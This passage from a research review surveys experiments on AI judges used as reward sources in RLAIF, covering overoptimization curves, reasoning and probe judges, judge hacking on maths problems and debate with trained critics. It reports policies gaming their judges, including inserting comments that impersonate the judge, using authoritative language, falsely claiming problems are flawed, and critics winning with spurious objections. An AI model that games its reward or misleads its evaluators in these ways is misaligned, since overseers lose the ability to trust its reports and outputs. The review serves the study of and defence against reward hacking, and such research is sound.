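
1. Researchers pick a strong model as the gold standard.
2. The gold standard scores or compares a large set of answers.
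3. Several weaker judges learn from those labels.
4. Each judge supplies the reward for a policy, and the gold standard scores the policy at intervals.

Because all the judges learn from the same source, researchers can vary the judges' size, data or training method one at a time. They can also compare a judge's static accuracy (its agreement with the gold standard on a fixed set of answers) with the quality of the policy it trains.

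### The original experiment, from 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this design at OpenAI. Its models date from the GPT-3 era, so its method and the shape of its curves now matter more than its exact numbers. The gold standard was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the winner. The judges had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and most of the policies had 1.2 billion.

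Gao and colleagues optimised against each judge in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the judge picks its favourite from n answers. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain R in the gold standard's score followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

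Here α determines the early gain and β how fast the judge's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls to zero when d is 5. Halving the judge's β doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, then found that it held for values up to 60,000.

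Larger judges had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the judge's size, so a larger judge mainly allowed training to continue for longer before quality fell. More labels also helped, but judges of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training a judge on the same labels four times made no difference, while using four times as many labels helped substantially. A KL penalty did not improve the gold standard's score at any given distance and acted much like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

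They also used the reinforcement learning formula to predict the effect of retraining the judge on fresh labels in each of k rounds. If α and β stay constant and each round covers a distance of d/k, the rounds together gain

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight, so each extra round adds less than the one before. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, and they expect the formula to fail for very short rounds. The fresh labels in their calculation also come from the gold standard, so the prediction applies to a judge that developers update from outside, not to a policy that becomes a better judge of its own work.

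Quality can rise and then fall in this way without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to results from methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. A quadratic curve in d fits about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general pattern.

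### How much more labels help

In 2022 the effect of the number of labels did not follow a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the largest gain that M comparisons can support within a KL budget of K grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The logarithm appears because comparisons help pick the best of the answers compared. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of m answers is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. Raising the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by about 40%. Doubling √(log M) from its value at 600 would take roughly 130 billion comparisons.

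Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Without noise in the labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gains. For the smallest judge, a curve in log M fitted about as well, but curves proportional to M or its square root fitted clearly worse. The pattern held when noise reversed a third of the labels. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so their results show how well a judge can choose answers, not what a policy learns from it. The results are still evidence against fast compounding, because under the formula each round would add a smaller gain than the last even if it doubled the stock of labels.

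### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, applied the four-step design to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. As their gold standard, they used scores from 0 to 9 given by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples that it had scored.

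Some judges learned to give the score directly. Others learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then had a stage of reinforcement learning with the reward

$$1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81}$$

where ŝ is the judge's score and s the gold standard's. An error of three points costs about 0.11 and an error of nine points costs the full 1. The researchers then used each judge to train policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps.

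Most policies ended up with nearly perfect scores from their own judges. But all the policies trained with direct-scoring judges showed severe reward hacking by the end, with low scores from the gold standard. Larger judges only delayed the hacking and raised the peak gold-standard score, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it either. By contrast, the gold-standard scores of policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply.

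Static agreement did not predict which judges would do this. The table gives it on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Judge | Agreement with gold standard | Policies' scores from the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, direct score, with rubrics from the gold standard | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
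| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard less often than either 14B judge did. It agreed about as often as the 8B judge that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, yet the two had opposite effects on the policies they trained. The judge therefore had to learn from the gold standard's own reasoning, not just write out reasoning before its verdict.

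The length of that reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained three 8B judges on short, medium and long versions, averaging 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Agreement rose from 79.9 to 86.0 and 89.3, and the policies' gold-standard scores improved in the same order. Reasoning gave the same advantage to judges that compared two answers instead of scoring one, but training with them took about six times as long.

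A likely explanation is that the answers in the static test came from other models, while the policy's answers changed throughout training. A judge that has learned only scores can do well on the test by using features that happen to correlate with high scores there, whereas one that has learned the gold standard's steps may still agree with it on unfamiliar answers.

### When the policy misleads the gold standard

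Agreement between judges is useful only if their verdicts are right. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the highest-scoring policies and found that the scores came from outputs that misled the training judge, the gold standard, and even GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark.

Because of this, a rise in both the judge's score and the gold standard's score could mean either that the policy improved or that it found a weakness the two models share. A fall in the gold standard's score while the judge's score rises is still good evidence of reward hacking. Judges that learn from the gold standard are especially likely to share its weaknesses, and the more closely they copy it, the less useful it is for finding their mistakes. Measuring static agreement doesn't solve this, because a shared mistake counts as a correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning judges trained policies that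 gpt-oss-120b scored more highly, but it doesn't establish that those policies were better.

Gao and colleagues thought their own policies were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, but warned that their scaling laws might break down for policies that could. Liu and colleagues' policies had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so manipulating a judge no longer requires a large model. The same outputs also misled GPT-4.1, so a second AI evaluator is not a sufficient check. Human readers and tasks with known answers provide better evidence, but the other experiments of this kind differ greatly in how much of either they include.

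### Peak and final scores in creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, reached nearly the opposite result about reasoning. They trained a 32B Qwen3 model to predict which of two stories had received more votes from Reddit users. The model agreed with the votes 79% of the time, and they used it as the gold standard. On its labels they trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which either gave a verdict directly or wrote out their reasoning first. They then used each judge to train policies by DPO, with the judge comparing new pairs of stories as the policy wrote them.

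The thinking judges had higher static accuracy at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained on direct judges reached a higher peak score from the gold standard. The average advantage was 126 Elo points, and in five of the eight settings it was larger than the statistical uncertainty in the match results. Policies trained on direct judges also lost fewer points between their peak and the end of the run, an average of 60 compared with 130 for those trained on thinking judges.

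Which judge looks better can depend on when the researchers measure. A 4B policy peaked at 803 points when trained with a 4B thinking judge that had learned from the gold standard's labels, but fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with the same judge, but without the judge first learning from those labels, scored 542 at that step. The first judge would therefore be the better choice only for a developer who stopped training at the right moment rather than running the full schedule. Stopping at the right moment requires a trustworthy gold standard during training, which developers working on open-ended tasks usually lack.

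Raychev and colleagues also saved the 4B thinking judge at several points in its training. Its static accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. The 250-step judge trained a better policy than the 300-step judge, so the last 50 steps raised the judge's static accuracy but made it less useful as a source of reward.

Judge size had a clearer effect. For a 4B policy, the average of the five best scores rose from 1,467 with a 4B direct judge to 1,630 with a 14B one. Among thinking judges, however, the 8B version did slightly better than the 14B. With a 4B thinking judge, a 4B policy peaked at around step 320 and an 8B policy at around step 130. This is a problem for the argument that gains compound, because a stronger policy may stop benefiting from an unchanged judge sooner. Gao and colleagues had found that policies of two sizes peaked at nearly the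 same KL divergence, but they were measuring distance from the initial policy rather than training steps, so the two results are hard to compare.

The evidence that these policies wrote better stories is weak. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy opened with the same line. A different and much larger Qwen3 model compared the best outputs from two settings and preferred the direct judge's policy in only 42 of 80 cases.

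These results conflict less with those of Liu and colleagues than they appear to. Raychev and colleagues trained their thinking judges by reinforcement learning alone, which also failed in the earlier study. The judges had no gold-standard reasoning to copy, because the gold standard gave its verdicts directly. In both studies, the more successful judges reached their verdicts the same way the gold standard did. This fits the suspicion that the gold standard favours policies trained by judges like itself. Raychev and colleagues raise a version of this possibility, in which the direct judges and the gold standard share preferences inherited from their original models, but they can't test it with their data.

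### A small judge that beat a larger one

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a cheaper way to score answers against rubrics. A small model may represent internally whether an answer meets a criterion, but its written verdicts may not reflect this reliably. The researchers therefore kept the model's weights fixed and trained a probe, a linear classifier that uses the model's internal state to estimate the probability that the answer meets the criterion. On a 0-to-1 measure of agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts, which served as the gold standard, the 1.7B model scored 0.443 with written verdicts and 0.835 with a probe.

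They then trained the same 4B policy on science questions with five different judges, and GPT-4o scored the results:

| Judge | Static agreement | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 1.7B probe trained the best policy and needed 2.3 hours of judging time, compared with 25 hours for the 8B judge that wrote out its verdicts. The whole run shortened only from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because judging runs in parallel and is only one part of training. The 8B probe was the most accurate judge but trained the worst policy. Xie and colleagues found that the larger probes gave more of the policy's answers scores near the extremes of the scale. This left smaller differences between the scores of answers to the same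 prompt, which slows training according to Razin and colleagues' theorem on reward variance.

The probe and the 8B judge differed in more than size and method. The probe was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts on 500 answers, at a cost of about $2.43, while the 8B judge had no such training. GPT-4o then graded the policies, so the probe had the advantage of having been trained to match the grader's verdicts. Two other checks suggest that training with the probe helped, but neither compares it with the 8B judge. Members of the research team, who did not know which policy had written which answer, preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases. The policy's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, also rose from 33.5% to 38.8%.

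### Tied scores and the format of the verdict

Zhang and colleagues measured the tie rate, the share of pairs of answers to the same prompt that receive equal rewards. For example, if six of eight answers earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, the six equal rewards form 15 of the 28 possible pairs, a tie rate of 53.6%. Under GRPO, each of the six gets an advantage of +0.47 and the worst answer gets −2.56. The policy learns mainly to avoid the worst answer and learns nothing about which of the six is best.

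The 0-to-10 ratings that reduced ties in these experiments also made the judge more consistent. In seven of eight settings, it gave the same verdict when asked again more often with ratings than with true-or-false answers. Finer distinctions and greater consistency could each help explain why training on ratings usually produced slightly better policies, even though the ratings weren't consistently more accurate.

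For two other choices, the option with better static quality also tended to give better training results. One was whether the judge explains its verdict before or after giving it. Giving the verdict first produced the best average policy score in 12 of 16 comparisons and the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, though many of the differences in policy scores were very small. The advantage was greatest with a weak 3B judge, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a mistaken explanation can lead such a judge to the wrong verdict. Explaining first may therefore help only judges that reason well.

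The other choice was whether to check all the criteria in a rubric at once. Checking them together saves computation, but it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and increased ties in seven. It led to a better policy in only six of 16 comparisons. The 3B judge also became more lenient, especially about criteria in the early and middle parts of the list.

### Changing the order of the labels

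A judge's usefulness can also depend on the order of its training data. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) observe that AI labels are least reliable for pairs that people also find hard to tell apart, so they train the reward model on easy pairs first. They make these by prompting a model for one deliberately good answer and one deliberately bad one. The second stage pairs an ordinary answer with a deliberately good or bad one. The last stage pairs two ordinary answers and uses labels from a 70B model.

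With an 8B Llama policy, this order gave a 95% win rate over the starting model on helpfulness, compared with 90% for conventional RLAIF using the same number of pairs. Shuffling the stages reduced the win rate to 87%, and reversing them reduced it to 82%. All three orders used the same kinds of pairs in the same proportions, so average label accuracy can't explain the differences between them. However, GPT-4o picked all the winners, and the experiment didn't check its choices against human judgments.

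### Written feedback instead of a single score

A score indicates how good an answer is but not what is wrong with it. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a 235B Qwen3 model write critiques of an 8B Llama policy's answers. In one method, the policy revises its answer after reading the critique, and training makes it more likely to produce successful revisions on its first attempt. In the other, the policy also learns to predict the critique.

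Training on scores alone gave 37% accuracy on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The first method gave 80% and the second gave 88%. The gains were much smaller on MATH-500, where accuracy rose from 53% with scores alone to 55% with the first method and 57% with the second. Letting the policy read critiques during ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help its first attempts at the puzzles, where accuracy stayed at 35%. Replacing the critique with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect gave worse results.

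These tasks have checkable answers, so measuring the improvement doesn't depend on a gold-standard model's judgments. But the critic was nearly 30 times the size of the policy, and a critique can contain part of the solution. Some of the gain may come from transferring the larger model's knowledge to the policy, as Sharma and colleagues found with preference labels from GPT-4.

### When static accuracy carries over to training

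Large differences in static accuracy tend to matter. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, training a 4B direct judge on the gold standard's labels raised the policy's peak from 476 to 961 points. Liu and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model used as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning improved policies very little. The reversals mostly occur among judges that already do well, whose accuracies differ by only a few points and whose other properties can matter more.

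Static accuracy is also a better guide when the judges are of the same kind. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust, whether that loss came from size or from more data. In both 2026 studies that varied the size of direct judges, larger judges generally trained better policies. The exception is Xie and colleagues' probes, whose larger versions also gave scores that were closer together.

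A judge's accuracy most dependably leads to better results when the judge only selects answers and the policy stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues had judges choose the best of 4 to 40 answers from a fixed policy. According to a separate grader, the chosen answer beat a single attempt in all 32 settings, and the average gain grew from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 with 40. A fixed policy can't drift towards answers that the judge scores wrongly, though the 2022 curves show that a judge choosing from enough answers will eventually select some of them.

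The policy drifts during training, so measuring static accuracy is mainly a way to discard poor judges with little compute. To choose between good ones, developers need to train a policy with each, as Lee and colleagues concluded in 2023. These experiments also indicate that the trial should last as long as the real training run, and that developers should have people assess the result or check it against known answers, rather than rely on the model that taught the judges.

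## Experiments where the right answer is known

Some of Liu and colleagues' policies earned high scores by misleading both their own judge and the stronger model that served as the gold standard. With mathematics problems, the gold standard can be a short program that compares the final answer with the known one, which persuasive writing can't affect. In most of these experiments, the judge sees the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer. The researchers keep that answer out of training and use it to track true accuracy separately from the judge's score.

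Mathematics stands in for tasks without an answer key, such as summarising long documents or open-ended research, since a developer who had the answers would train on them directly. As a control, researchers can replace the judge with the true answers to see how much the policy could have learned from the same training. The main drawback is that a correct final number doesn't prove the reasoning was sound.

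The judge's pass rate depends on the policy's accuracy, a, and on how the judge treats right and wrong answers:

$$\text{pass rate}=a\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-a)\cdot\text{FPR}$$

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, points out that the pass rate, the share of answers the judge accepts, can exceed the policy's accuracy a by at most 1 − a, because only accepted wrong answers can push it above a. If the policy is right 90% of the time, the pass rate can overstate its accuracy by no more than 10 points. If the policy is right 20% of the time, the limit is 80 points.

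Zhou's own experiment came close to that limit. A 4B Qwen3 model answered grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, judged its own answers, and trained on those judgments with DPO. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring an answer format that suppressed the model's reasoning. When models could reason step by step, they started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only about 9 to 12 points. The large gap therefore shows what can happen on problems that a model mostly fails.

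### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used separate, frozen judges to train two policies, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief imitation training on 2,000 GSM8K solutions, the policies solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. Wang then trained them with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, without a KL penalty. The judge was prompted only to assess whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was a rescaled version of its probability of answering "Yes" rather than "No".

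These are the results for the smaller policy after 150 steps:

| Judge | Judge's AUC at the start | Policy's accuracy (33% at the start) | Answers the judge accepts | Depth of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 9% | 68% → 100% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 25% | 57% → 91% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 33% | 47% → 58% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3B | 0.762 | 11% | 60% → 91% | 0.83 |
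| Llama 8B | 0.842 | 30% | 60% → 88% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 2% | 62% → 100% | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 21% | 59% → 94% | 0.85 |
| None (true answers) | – | 32% | – | – |

AUC measures the judge's quality. It is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer from the policy above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To measure the depth of hacking, Wang set a threshold at which each judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers, then followed the share of wrong answers that passed:

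$$h=\frac{\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_0}{1-\text{FPR}_0}$$

FPR₀ is the false positive rate at the start of training. With the 3B Qwen judge, it was about 27%. The rate averaged 86% over steps 101 to 150, so the policy had raised it about four fifths of the way from its starting value to 100%.

The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings of policy and judge where Wang recorded it. Accuracy, averaged over each pairing's two to four runs, never rose more than four points above its starting level, and it fell under the weaker judges. Under the 3B Qwen judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%.

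Most of the accepted mistakes were ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge, the best of the group, accepted this solution with a score of 0.82.

Wang examined 220 accepted answers that the answer-checking program had marked wrong. The first error was a faulty plan, such as a missing step, in 127 of them, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than the rejected answers they were paired with, and a filter for long or strange-looking text would not have caught them.

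Even when the right answer is known, the program that checks for it can make mistakes. In a separate check of 300 accepted answers that the program had marked wrong, 17 were right. The program had taken the last number in the text as the answer, which fails if a solution ends with "240 oysters in 2 hours". Twelve of the 17 came from a single pairing, and correcting for them barely changed the other results.

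### Gains that were mostly sharpening

The training samples alone would have suggested progress, since their accuracy rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairings. For the smaller policy under the 3B Qwen judge, for example, it rose from 24% to 39%. But training and held-out accuracy aren't directly comparable, because the policy sampled its tokens at random in training and always took the most likely token in the held-out test.

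After 50 training steps with the 3B Qwen judge, Wang measured accuracy on the same held-out problems with random sampling and with the most likely token chosen every time. With random sampling, the smaller policy gained 13 points and the larger one 23. With the most likely tokens, the gains were 0.4 and 3.5 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The policies had mainly become more likely to produce the answers they already favoured, which is the sharpening that Huang and colleagues describe. Two other pairings showed the same pattern.

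Policies trained on the true answers also sharpened in the first 50 steps, so sharpening isn't itself a sign of hacking. But it makes sampled accuracy a poor test of whether the policy has learned anything new from a judge. One weakness of Wang's check is that the starting accuracies were two or three points lower than in the original logs. Wang couldn't find the reason, but using the logged values would not change the conclusion.

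In control runs, 150 steps of training on true answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The same training could therefore improve this policy, but it had failed to do so when the judges supplied the rewards. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its lack of improvement under the judges is weak evidence about them. Its sharp drop in accuracy under the weaker judges is stronger evidence, because its accuracy stayed roughly level when it trained on true answers.

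### Judge quality and the depth of hacking

A judge's AUC is a useful but imprecise guide to how well it resists hacking. Across the 12 pairings, the correlation between AUC and the depth of hacking was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so hacking tended to be shallower with better judges. Within each family, the larger judge did better. But the 3B Qwen judge and the 8B Llama judge had almost the same AUC and ended up at depths of 0.82 and 0.67. Depths for the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

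A rival explanation is that hacking depends on the gap in ability between judge and policy. The difference matters for the argument for compounding gains. If the gap decides, every improvement in the policy makes an unchanged judge easier to hack, so the judge must keep improving too. If the judge's own quality decides, a good enough judge could remain useful while the policy improves. Wang defines the gap as

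$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}}-\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

where a is the policy's starting accuracy. For the 0.5B policy with the 3B Qwen judge, the gap is 2.40. For the 1.5B policy with the 7B Qwen judge, it is 1.49. If a larger gap protected the judge, hacking should have taken at least as long in the pairing with the 3B judge. Instead it reached a depth of one half after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge. A second comparison that Wang chose in advance pointed the same way.

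Twelve pairings are too few to settle the question. With only two policies, the gap is the AUC on another scale minus one of two constants, so the two explanations make similar predictions. Depth correlated more weakly with the gap, at −0.30, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The pairings also share judges and policies, which makes these intervals too narrow.

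Wang also had no clear case of a judge weaker than its policy. The only smaller judge, a 0.6B Qwen3 model, solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, almost as many as the 1.5B policy it supervised. None of the judges reasoned before answering. Wang cites a 2026 study by Yuzhen Huang and colleagues, *From Accuracy to Robustness*, in which more accurate mathematics checkers were still vulnerable to hacking, especially after fine-tuning. The link between AUC and resistance to hacking may therefore not hold for judges trained specifically for judging.

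### A judge that did as well as the answer key

Training against a judge that isn't shown the correct answer can work. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a 1.7B Qwen3 policy with a 26B judge from their company, FuturixAI. The judge outputs a probability that the final answer is correct, without writing any text. The researchers average the probabilities from both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then calibrate the average on 1,024 labelled answers from other models. If the calibration works, about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct.

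Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8% after 100 steps of GRPO. The same training with the answer key reached 76.9%, while random rewards added only 0.65 points, too little to distinguish from noise. The judge's scores also continued to track correctness as the policy changed. On the policy's own answers, its average calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying model's ordinary next-token probabilities.

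The judge did less well when the researchers trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed. Training with the judge still raised MATH-500 accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training with the answer key, a difference that was not statistically significant. On these problems, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Its errors were therefore largest where the policy had the most to learn, which matches Zhou's point about low accuracy.

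Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment is hard to compare with Wang's. Its judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, as in Wang's pairing of a 0.5B policy with a 7B judge, but Wang's 0.5B policy didn't measurably improve even when trained with the true answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor also used a small KL penalty and trained for only 100 steps. Their result shows that a strong, calibrated judge can replace the answer key for one short run, but not that it would remain reliable in a long one.

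### Adding a critic

Calibration doesn't help if the judge can't detect the error. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI looks for errors. A judge that would miss a mistake on its own might recognise it once an opponent has pointed it out. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on AIME-style maths problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

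Their policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so for most of the training a weaker model supervised a stronger one. This resembles a company using its previous model to train its next. Training worked as follows:

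1. The policy reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The same model, now with a critic's instructions, writes a short argument about the solution.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

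Training the solver and the critic updates the same weights. In a post about the work, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that only the solver's first answer matters after training. The critic is there to make the reward more accurate, and developers would discard its arguments.

Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the true answers as the reward. The critic recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the truth. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that training with a critic had a higher peak than training without one. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because it treats several answers to the same question as independent evidence. The figures come from three runs without a critic, four with a critic and only one with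 the true answers.

The difference after the peak was more important than the two extra points. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the judge's score kept rising. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak for many more steps, which helps developers who can't tell when to stop training.

### How well the judge held up

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is equivalent to

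$$\text{MCC}=(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{p(1-p)}}$$

where a is the policy's accuracy and p is the judge's pass rate. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.63. If it later accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones, its verdicts are still correct 72% of the time, but its MCC has fallen to 0.20. Simple agreement would hide most of the damage, because accepting nearly everything looks accurate when most answers are right.

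Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. It also learned to use authoritative language and to claim that problems were flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. These tactics are much more manipulative than the plain mistakes in Wang's study, perhaps because the policy was far more capable.

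The tactics also worked on new problems. The difference in reward between training problems and unseen ones was smaller with the AI judge than with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit the same weakness in the judge on many questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question. Testing a policy on new problems would therefore not reveal the hacking unless the tester also knew the answers.

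With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Part of the difference may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep it stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. The debate solver therefore had less opportunity to learn to mislead the judge by any given step. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would show how much this matters. Slower training doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the debate's accuracy levelled off at a higher point and the solver didn't develop the same tactics late in training.

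Other changes to the judging task failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking than scoring one at a time, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness. Making the policy write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper. The result for comparisons matters beyond mathematics because many AI-feedback methods rely on pairwise comparisons.

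### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its arguments grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones. They think debate training with current models will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

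The limits didn't make the critic honest. Its default instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did later, because confirming a solution lost it votes. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems, and with a 150-word limit it used bold type and emphatic language. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare its intended role to a defence attorney's, which is to argue the case regardless of guilt. On that view, misleading arguments are acceptable as long as the solver's first answer improves. They still consider the critic's tactics a serious limitation, because a word limit that stops bluster may also exclude a valid but complicated objection.

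Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained models to debate mathematics problems before a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy increased, but judge hacking got worse as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that differences in setup explain the contrast. Wells and colleagues' Qwen3 policy could already solve most of their problems, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models. The two studies differ in too many ways to confirm this explanation, and Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits show that the same failure can occur in their setup.

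A solver's accuracy can rise even as its judge gets worse. Suppose a harsh critic leads the judge to reject 80% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones. A correct answer is still four times as likely to pass as a wrong one. Rad and colleagues' J is 0.15 here, which is small but positive, so training still favours correct answers. A solver that hacks the judge does more harm than the harsh critic, because wrong answers become the ones that earn the reward.

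It is also unclear whether the critic has to learn alongside the solver. Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic did no better than having none, and concluded that training both was essential. They also cite a 2026 study by Gould and colleagues, which picked the best of several outputs instead of training. In that study, a critic improved accuracy, but optimising it added little. A critic may need training only when the solver has many steps to adapt to it, but no experiment here tests that directly.

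### The judge's quality or its gap to the policy

Kenton and colleagues write in their abstract that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", which is the gap explanation. Their main evidence is that the policy hacked the judge faster after they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. But this change both made the judge worse and widened its disadvantage relative to the policy, so the result fits either explanation.

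Wang's design is better suited to separating the two explanations because it varied both the judge and the policy. Wang found that the judge's quality predicted the depth of hacking and found no support for the gap explanation, but in almost every case the judge was at least as large as the policy. Kenton and colleagues studied a judge that the policy overtook. The gap might matter only after the policy overtakes the judge, for example if the policy discovers types of error that the judge can't follow at all. The studies also differ in that Wang's judges gave a one-word verdict, while Kenton and colleagues' standard judge could work through the problem.

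Whether debate helps seems to depend on the abilities of both the judge and the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) finds that debate is better than hearing one side, but only if the weak judge is above a certain level of ability. Kenton and colleagues, summarizing that research, add that the critic must also be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These experiments used debate without training the models, so they show when a critic's argument is informative but not how long it stays informative under training.

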